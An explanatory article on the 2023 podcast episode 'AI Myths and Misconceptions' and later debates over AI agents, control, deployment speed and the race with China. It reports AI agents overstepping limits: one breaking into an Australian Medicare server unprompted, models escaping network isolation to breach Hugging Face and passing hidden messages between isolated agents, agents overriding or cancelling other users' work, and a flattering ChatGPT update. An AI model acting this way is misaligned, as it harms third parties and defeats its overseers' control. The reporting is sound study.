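# "AI Myths and Misconceptions" (2023), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention

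## What is the episode, and what was it answering?

"AI Myths and Misconceptions" is a 27-minute episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast on technology and society from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The Center published it on 11 May 2023. Two months earlier the hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, had given a talk called "The AI Dilemma", in which they warned that companies were releasing powerful AI systems to the public faster than anyone could make them safe. Many people watched the talk online, and some raised objections. In the episode, Harris and Raskin answer five of these objections, which they call myths.

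Harris is a former design ethicist at Google. In 2013, while working there, he wrote a presentation on how technology companies compete for users' attention. It went viral, and at the end of 2015 he left to work on the problem full time. Raskin is an interface designer who also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which applies AI to animal communication. They founded the Center with Randima Fernando in 2018, and the podcast followed a year later. The wider public knows them from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama in which they and other former technology workers explain how social media platforms profit from holding attention and how that affects users. About 38 million households watched it in its first month. According to The Singju Post's transcript of "The AI Dilemma", Raskin said the film was really about a race that no single player could stop. He and Harris applied that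 idea to AI.

### The talk

In April 2026, Tristan Harris told the podcaster Sam Harris that calls from friends at AI labs in January 2023 had prompted the presentation (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). The friends warned him that a jump in capabilities was coming, that governments were not ready for it and that the race between the companies was out of control. He and Raskin then interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and took the resulting presentation to New York, Washington and San Francisco. The version most people have seen comes from a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, where the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the pair.

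The talk starts from three rules. The first is that whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Raskin argued, for example, that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate.

Harris and Raskin's main example is social media, which they call humanity's "first contact" with AI. Harris told the audience that humanity lost this first contact. Social media platforms use a fairly simple AI that predicts which post or video will keep a person scrolling. Engineers designed it to maximize engagement, and the speakers say this unintentionally caused addiction, polarization and a weakened democracy. By the time people noticed, journalism, elections and teenage social life all depended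 on the platforms, so regulating the companies' products had become very hard.

"Second contact" is with language models. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers take a passage of writing, hide a word or the text that comes next, have the system guess it, and adjust the system's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the guess. They repeat this on text from a large part of the internet. Then they usually train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a language model that people use through a chat window.

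Raskin told the audience that the same method works on images, sound and DNA, since a developer can cut any of these into pieces, line the pieces up and have the system predict the missing ones. He argued that fields of research that used to have separate textbooks had been merging since 2017, and that an advance in one was now an advance in all. He and Harris named the new systems "Gollems", a play on the initials of "generative large language multimodal models" and on the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life. They meant the name to suggest abilities that nobody had put in. As models grew, they rather suddenly began to do arithmetic or answer questions in Persian, and the experts the pair had spoken to could not explain how or when such skills appeared.

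Much of the hour is about harms that could follow from releasing such systems widely. Software could already clone a voice from three seconds of audio, which makes it unsafe for a bank or parent to rely on recognizing a voice. Raskin described using the technology behind ChatGPT to find a security hole in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it. He also imagined a system that practises persuasion against itself, as game-playing programs practise Go, until it is more persuasive than any human. Companies that had competed for attention would now compete for intimacy, each wanting its chatbot to be the user's closest companion. Snapchat had just added a chatbot to its app, and Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a trip with someone 18 years older. The chatbot called the plan fun and suggested candles or music for the child's first sexual experience.

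The episode used that exchange to support another claim, that the guardrails people assume are in place don't exist. Harris said that 30 people were building AI for every one working on its safety, and complained that most of the research now happens inside companies with a profit motive.

In the best-known line of the talk, Harris told the room that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from their inability to control AI. He compared this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers give it a one-in-ten chance of going down. The figure comes from a 2022 expert survey, which the Center for Humane Technology's video listing for *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) cites as its first reference. Critics dispute what the figure shows. It fits a little oddly in a talk about the race to deploy AI, because Raskin told the audience that a takeover by superhuman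 AI, though "a significant and real concern", was not what they had come to discuss.

Harris proposed to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models while research continued, rather than halt AI altogether. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Raskin relayed two other suggestions, that companies should know who is getting access to a new model and that they should be liable if it leaks and does damage. Both also wanted a televised national discussion among the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic figures, modeled on the panel that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

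### From the talk to the episode

On 14 March, five days after the presentation in San Francisco, OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT. The Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), on 24 March. The episode notes open with GPT-4 and the complaint that it had reached the public before anyone understood its capabilities.

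The same day, the *New York Times* published an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023), published in *Fortune*, summarizes their argument that AI's command of language lets it manipulate the "operating system of civilization", since laws, stories and policies are made of words. They asked world leaders to buy time to upgrade 19th-century institutions, but proposed no specific regulation.

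The Center for Humane Technology uploaded the video of the talk to YouTube on 5 April. Harris shared it on 13 April and urged his followers to "share it widely", as quoted in a hostile Techdirt review, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. By the time of the episode on 11 May, the video had over 1.6 million views. The Center has since put the figure at 3.6 million on *The AI Dilemma*, its page about the talk's influence.

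### The five myths

The Center published show notes with the episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), which list the myths and a short answer to each. The account here rests on those notes. They give the position that Harris and Raskin put out under the Center's name, in summary, and their wording need not match what either man said aloud. In order, the myths and answers are:

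1. The net good of AI outweighs the net bad. AI may help to solve some complex problems, but if the solutions land in a broken and dysfunctional society, it is unclear how many of them anyone can realize.
2. The only way to get safe AI products is to test and deploy them in society as quickly as possible. Testing with real people is one thing. Building immature technology straight into basic social infrastructure is another, because the economy quickly comes to depend on it.
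3. We can't afford to pause or slow down, because this is a race and we need to stay ahead of China. The race should be over who can safely harness AI within their own society, and the West's haste is in fact helping China to catch up.
4. We shouldn't worry about AI because it is "just a tool". Conventional tools cannot run in an autonomous loop, whereas anyone can give GPT-4 a goal and have it make a plan and carry it out. Nor will it be possible to hold such systems accountable for the effects.
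5. The biggest threats come from bad actors who abuse AI. There will be some, but the biggest risk lies in normal, average uses that speed up processes already harming society and the planet. Capitalism is itself misaligned with good outcomes, in this view, and AI will supercharge it.

Most of this was already in the talk, and some of it was also framed there as an imagined objection and a reply. Harris had granted in March that AI would bring medical discoveries, but argued that dangers such as easily made bioweapons "undermine all the other benefits". He was still making this argument in a 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, where he said that a cancer drug cannot prevent an engineered pathogen, but the pathogen can destroy the world in which the drug matters.

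In its answer on fast release, the episode goes back to a comparison of how long products took to reach 100 million users. Facebook took four and a half years and ChatGPT took two months. Harris likened public deployment at that speed to above-ground nuclear testing.

The pair had told the San Francisco audience that unregulated deployment would leave American society incoherent and so weaker against China. They also argued that Chinese developers follow American ones closely and benefit from models that leak or that companies publish openly. The objection about China evidently persisted, because later in 2023 the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* devoted an episode to it, with Jeffrey Ding and Karen Hao as guests. The podcast's episode list describes "But what about China?" as a common counterpoint.

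The reply to "just a tool" changed most between March and May. In the March talk, Harris had been careful to add that he was "not saying that they're agentic", only that the models had abilities nobody had designed. Nine weeks later, the argument centred on agents, the field's term for language models that run in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, and the model writes a plan. Software carries out the first step, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and passes the result back to the model, which decides on the next step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

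The answer about bad actors applies the old argument about social media to AI, that the damage came from ordinary use under a bad incentive. Its anti-capitalist turn is easier to understand alongside the episode's reading list. In *Spotlight*, the description shown in podcast apps, Harris and Raskin recommend "Misalignment, AI & Moloch", a piece on the game theory underlying the modern economy and the pressure that AI will add to it.

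Two other complaints often accompany these five, though neither has a heading in the show notes. One is that a language model is "just autocomplete", a machine that guesses the next word. This resembles the "just a tool" objection, since both imply that the technology is too simple to be dangerous. Raskin had answered a version of it in March, when he told the audience that the label "stochastic parrot" (a system that strings words together by statistics, without understanding them) "minimizes it in a way that's not quite right". His evidence was an AI-generated picture of a plastic mascot melting in hot soup, which he took as a sign that the model had learned something about plastic and heat.

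The other complaint is that progress in AI is inevitable, so talking about slowing down is pointless. This is close to the objection about China, because a race that nobody can leave would make progress inevitable. Harris has answered it in another episode of the podcast, where he compared the belief to casting a spell, because if everyone who builds AI thinks it can't be stopped, no one will stop it. He then asked whether AI would still come into the world "by the laws of physics" if no one on earth wanted it.

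The Center also had to correct the episode because Raskin had attributed a concern about safety to the head of OpenAI's alignment team, the group that tries to make the company's models do what people intend. The concern came from Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment at OpenAI and left in 2021. By December of that year, when the research podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him, he was working at the Alignment Research Center. The error is small, but it matters because Harris and Raskin's authority on AI rests largely on warnings they pass on from inside the labs, and a current head of safety doubting his employer's product is different evidence from a former employee doubting it. Still, Christiano was hardly an outsider. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast has credited him with leading the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings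 that "The AI Dilemma" had compared to clicker training for a dog.

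## Is AI just a tool, and do its dangers come mainly from bad actors?

People who call AI "just a tool" usually mean that its users are responsible for any harm it does. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, so the person who swings it is responsible for the damage. The Center for Humane Technology rejects the comparison because AI, unlike conventional tools, can run in an autonomous loop.

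Taken literally, the claim about conventional tools is wrong, because thermostats and share-trading programs both run in a loop without anyone touching them. But an engineer has to decide in advance what a thermostat measures and how it responds. The loops that appeared in spring 2023 were new because the software wrote its own next step, based on a goal the user had typed in ordinary English.

### Auto-GPT and the loop

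The best-known of these programs was Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released as free, open-source code at the end of March 2023. It contained no new AI model. It sent text to GPT-4 and acted on the text that came back. Suppose a user wanted a report comparing waterproof headphones under $100:

1. The user typed in the goal. Auto-GPT put it into a prompt, together with a list of commands that GPT-4 could use, such as searching the web, reading a page or writing a file.
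2. GPT-4 replied with a short plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, for example a search for headphone reviews.
3. Auto-GPT ran the search. By default it asked the user to approve each command first, but the user could switch this off.
4. Auto-GPT added the search results to its record of the task and sent the record back to GPT-4.
5. GPT-4 wrote a revised plan and another command, and the cycle began again.

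It worked poorly. GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so on a longer task the record of earlier steps no longer fit. It often repeated the same search or invented subtasks that led nowhere, while the user paid for every step. Errors also accumulate in a loop. If each step goes right 95% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%, so a modest gain in reliability can turn a system that usually fails into a useful one. The Center was right about how such a system is built, but it overstated what one could finish in May 2023.

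### The autocomplete objection

Training a machine to guess the next word can teach it other skills, such as multiplication. This matters because some people accept the earlier points and still doubt that such a machine could do much harm in a loop. A language model gives a probability to every word that might fill the gap in "A shop sold 17 boxes of 6 pens, which makes ___ pens." Early in training, it may have learned only that a number belongs there, and give "102" a probability of 2%. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 3.9 at 2% and about 0.1 at 90%. Lowering it over an enormous amount of text favours any internal procedure that gives the correct words a high probability, such as multiplication for the sentence about pens.

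Learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human ability either. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, then print the product followed by the two primes. A model that has seen only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. No model learns to do everything that would lower its penalty, but the limits come from its size, data and computing power, not from the training goal. Developers also no longer rely on prediction alone. They now have models attempt problems with checkable answers, and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones.

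A more careful version of the objection is that language models have no goals. *GPTs and other gollems* (2023), a personal essay written against Harris and Raskin's talk, compares a language model to a fitted linear regression, which returns an output for any input but has no goal. Social media algorithms do have a goal, engagement, and they pursue it by learning from every click. Language models, on this account, have no equivalent of the like button, so Harris and Raskin had applied a criticism of social media to a technology it did not fit.

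This was a fair point about a bare model in 2023, but it holds up less well now. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and traced part of the problem to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are very nearly a like button. An agent also has a goal, whether or not a bare model has one, because the user types it in at the first step.

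### What agents do now

By late 2026, agents do much more than compare headphones, and it is hard to call them autocomplete if the word implies weakness. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that many agents working together produced OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier-Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

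An incident in Australia bears more directly on whether an agent is a tool. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

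The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But the agent had been assigned research, and it broke into a government server without being told to, which a simple tool like a hammer could not do. OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

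### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best case for still treating AI as a tool. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and restated its thesis that September in their newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity, so they don't consider it trivial. They argue that a long chain of events separates a gain in what AI can do from its impact on society, and that both benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. Individuals, companies and governments therefore have many chances to intervene along the way.

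Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between aligning an AI system and controlling it. Aligning a system means getting it to aim at what people intend. Controlling it means keeping its effects within bounds even if its aims are wrong, for instance by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They think control without alignment is possible, "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and requires no scientific breakthrough. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them just by becoming more capable.

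The mathematics result is consistent with this view, which predicts slow impacts even if capabilities rise quickly, but the Medicare breach counts against it. The portal's security was the kind of external limit that is supposed to hold, and it failed. OpenAI, one of the companies best placed to control an agent, had run one without the usual safeguards of its public models and took almost two months to document what had happened. Restricting the agent's network access or fixing the server would not have required a scientific breakthrough, so the incident is compatible with the claim that people can control agents, though it gives little reason to expect that they will.

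A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. It argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Its author calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", yet thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. The two Princeton authors acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively.

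### Who answers for an agent?

The Center ends its answer on tools by claiming that, because agents are autonomous, "it won't be possible to hold them accountable" for their effects. If "them" means the agents, this is true, since no court can usefully fine a program. But it matters more whether courts and regulators can hold the people who build and run the program accountable.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still raise other defences, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct led to the harm.

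Australian law was not ready for OpenAI's Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian AI experts called for the company's prosecution, and that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether it had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. In November his government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that block independent checks or do not report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Most of this is still a plan. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*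 (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but set no reporting rule or start date.

The claim that autonomy puts agents beyond accountability is therefore too strong, and it may give the heads of AI companies an excuse. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complains that they talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

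### Misuse and ordinary use

The fifth myth, as the Center words it, is that the biggest threats come from bad actors and "not the AI itself". The reply is that they come from ordinary use and then from "late stage capitalism". It doesn't describe AI systems that do harm nobody asked for, as in the Medicare case, which would support the opposite view. The reply is a claim about the economy, and it could be true or false whether AI systems do what their users want or break into servers instead.

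In September 2026, as Barrett recounts, Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on criminals and state-sponsored groups that had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Such a report is evidence that bad actors are trying to misuse AI, but it can't establish that they are the main danger. A company that looks for abuse on its own service will find it, but has no comparable way to detect harm from millions of people using the product as intended.

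*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI could cause harm without bad actors. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A consumer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the consumer earns wages too. Likewise, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. Voting and boycotts matter, but these systems serve people in large part because they would stop working without them.

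If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most human work, that dependence fades. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each system can also weaken the others, as when companies use their growing wealth to lobby against regulation. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough to stop it.

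This supports the Center's emphasis on ordinary use, but the diagnosis is different. The Center considers the economic system already misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, but they describe today's systems as "fairly aligned" and worry about losing what keeps them so. Their account also doesn't depend on capitalism, since a state that owned all the AI would need its citizens just as little. The argument is largely a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes this paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remained a poor substitute for people in much of the economy, institutions would still depend on them.

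In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when several people each send their own agent to use a shared resource. They used five leading models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a meal or trip. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. Nobody told the agents to behave badly, and good compromises were available.

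The teams did worse in all four settings. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the average scores in the first three were:

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | Value of merged code, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
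| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always went out to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent finalised the order before the message reached its working text. Agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one made an edit that went against the request, such as removing an item someone had asked for.

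As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on selfish agents.

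So ordinary delegation can leave a group worse off with no criminal involved. The remedies had little to do with capitalism. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above its coordinator, when researchers told the agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. In the shared orders, a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, against 46% when the researchers just ran them again. These are design problems, which a designer can often fix where one organization controls the setting. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which arise on their own may have no team lead or agreed instructions. In those systems, the incentives that the Center worries about matter more.

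### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

The first myth is that AI's net good outweighs its net bad. The Center replies that a dysfunctional society may fail to realize many of the solutions AI offers. On this view, once a remedy has been invented, somebody still has to approve it, pay for it and get it to the people who need it. If the institutions responsible for this don't work, getting better at inventing remedies makes little difference.

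AI as Normal Technology offers some support for this, although the two camps are far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, while regulation and other constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI's productivity gains can feed an arms race without benefiting society.

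The investor Marc Andreessen made the optimistic case for AI in a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He argues that intelligence is behind nearly everything that has raised living standards, from medicine to energy, and that AI can augment it in every field. He calls developing and spreading AI a moral obligation. He does not expect mass unemployment, because he argues that new technology lowers prices, and people then spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He also does not expect the owners of AI to keep the gains, since they make the most money by selling to everyone. He accepts only one of the common worries about harm within society, which is misuse, and he would address it with existing criminal law and with AI used for defence.

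Andreessen has a large stake in being right. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Earlier he suggests discounting the warnings of people who are paid to worry about AI, and by that standard readers should discount his reassurance too. His arguments still deserve an answer on their merits. The evidence that intelligent people live better lives is a weak guide to what happens when everyone has access to an intelligent program. The history of automation is stronger evidence, because earlier machines did destroy jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment.

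The argument is weakest where Andreessen imagines AI replacing all human labour. He expects prices to fall to almost nothing and consumers' spending power to soar, but he does not explain where their money would come from. Most consumers get it from wages, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that when wages disappear, household consumption declines too, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

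The Center's answer doesn't settle the matter either. It gives a reason to think that a dysfunctional society realizes only a small fraction of AI's possible benefits. But AI is harmful on balance only if its harms exceed the benefits that society does realize, and the show notes estimate neither. Dysfunction may also reduce the harms, since a hospital that is slow to adopt a useful diagnostic system is also slow to adopt a harmful one. Slow institutions offer no protection, however, against an engineered pathogen, the example Harris has used elsewhere.

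At most, then, the answer shows that the total is uncertain and that nobody should take the benefits for granted. That was enough for Harris and Raskin, because they had asked for slower public deployment, not an end to AI. Judging that proposal would mean comparing the benefits people lose by waiting with the harms they avoid.

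## Does safety require fast release, and does China rule out slowing down?

The Center's second and third myths, about fast release and China, are both arguments against waiting. If either is true, slower deployment would be dangerous as well as depriving people of benefits.

### The case for early release

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems, watches what people do with them and fixes what goes wrong, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the reasons in a February 2023 essay, "Planning for AGI and beyond". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI generally smarter than humans.) He argued that no company can predict every use and abuse of a new system, so it has to discover some faults after release, preferably while its systems are too weak to do much damage. People and governments also need time to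 adapt, and it is hard for them to prepare for something they have never seen. A lab that worked in secret until it had a very powerful system would get only one chance to release it safely.

The Center's wording of the myth, in which companies deploy "as quickly as possible", is cruder than this. OpenAI said in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, for instance if deployment sped up an unsafe race. Still, society doesn't have much time to adapt to a product that gains 100 million users in two months.

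The Center's distinction between testing AI with real people and building it into basic services is a good reply, because iterative deployment works only if a company can withdraw a faulty product. Once a hospital has reorganized its admissions around an AI system, switching it off does harm too. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

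Some harms also take too long to appear. A company can find out within days whether its chatbot flatters people, but not whether a child who confides in it for two years will find it harder to make friends. In Your Undivided Attention's *Feed Drop* (2025), a conversation with the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell, Harris said the Center was developing tests that would simulate a person using a product for a year or two, then check whether that person had become more dependent on it. Such tests could run before release. But researchers would need data on real users to know whether the simulated ones behave like them, so OpenAI's argument still has some merit here.

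A staged release is a compromise between releasing a model widely at once and holding it back. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. This resembles the suggestion Raskin relayed in 2023 that companies should know who gets access to a new model. A company can learn something from its first customers before millions of people rely on the system, although a small, vetted group won't reveal everything a mass audience would.

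### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI learned some of its hardest lessons in 2026 from models it had not released. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the models reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. They also wrote files to that service to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another.

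On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest model for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after another escape, in which an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later.

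These incidents pose a problem for both sides of the 2023 argument. OpenAI had not learned from years of public releases how to contain a stronger model in its own laboratory. But Harris and Raskin had proposed slowing public deployment while research continued, which would not have prevented a failure in research.

OpenAI has since changed what it asks for before a model moves forward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out OpenAI's three stages: research, internal use, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to each new stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.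 During research it relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

OpenAI found the faults behind both pauses without releasing the models to the public, which is good evidence against the second myth as the Center words it. This doesn't show that internal tests find every fault, and the July test ended in a break-in at another company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares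 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay at least partly answers Barrett, who had complained in September that Amodei was calling for a general slowdown when he could simply slow his own company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and adds that the group's forecasting model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods. The group expects a larger effect from a rule that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislators to require, would delay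 the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. These are forecasts of capability, however, and Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks could be useful for that work even if the next model arrives almost on time.

### What China is racing for

The Center's call for a race to harness AI safely is partly a judgement about what counts as winning, so evidence can't settle it. But it would be risky advice if the Chinese government were trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

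The podcast returned to the question in an August 2023 episode, *The AI 'Race'*, with the academic Jeffrey Ding and the journalist Karen Hao. The episode notes recommend a paper in which Ding argues that a state's power depends heavily on how widely it adopts innovations. On this view, a country can invent a technology first and still gain less from it than a rival that uses it better. The hosts also had to correct Ding's statement that the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips applied only to military users. The controls require a licence for exports to any user based in China. The correction matters because a country short of chips has more trouble overtaking a rival that slows down.

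A later episode, recorded in 2025, featured the technology analyst Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Harris opened it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when an American government report credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles, although by his account it had four. In the transcript from the Center for Humane Technology, Xu says that China's national AI strategy, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on putting AI into sectors such as manufacturing and science. Sheehan argues that a government with a limited stock of chips that wanted a secret crash programme would not tell local officials across the country to use them up on hospitals and factories. Money was also short, since venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021.

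Neither guest claimed certainty. The founder of DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, does believe in AGI, and Sheehan would not rule out a hidden data centre in western China. The guests' evidence is also more than a year old.

American companies have described AI as a race with China when seeking government money or opposing regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024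 Andreessen's firm, a16z, paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

This history is a reason to check such claims, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. The effect on China is more worrying. Researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in summer 2025 when Washington published an AI plan that opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

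### Does Western haste help China catch up?

The Center also claims that Western haste is helping China. American work can reach Chinese developers in several ways, and speed matters more for some of these ways than for others.

The simplest is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In 2023, many of the strongest open-weight models were American, and Chinese developers could build on them. This explains less now that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release strong ones of their own.

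Published methods have helped everyone. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and anyone could use it. Chinese laboratories publish too, so knowledge flows both ways. A company can release products quickly while keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

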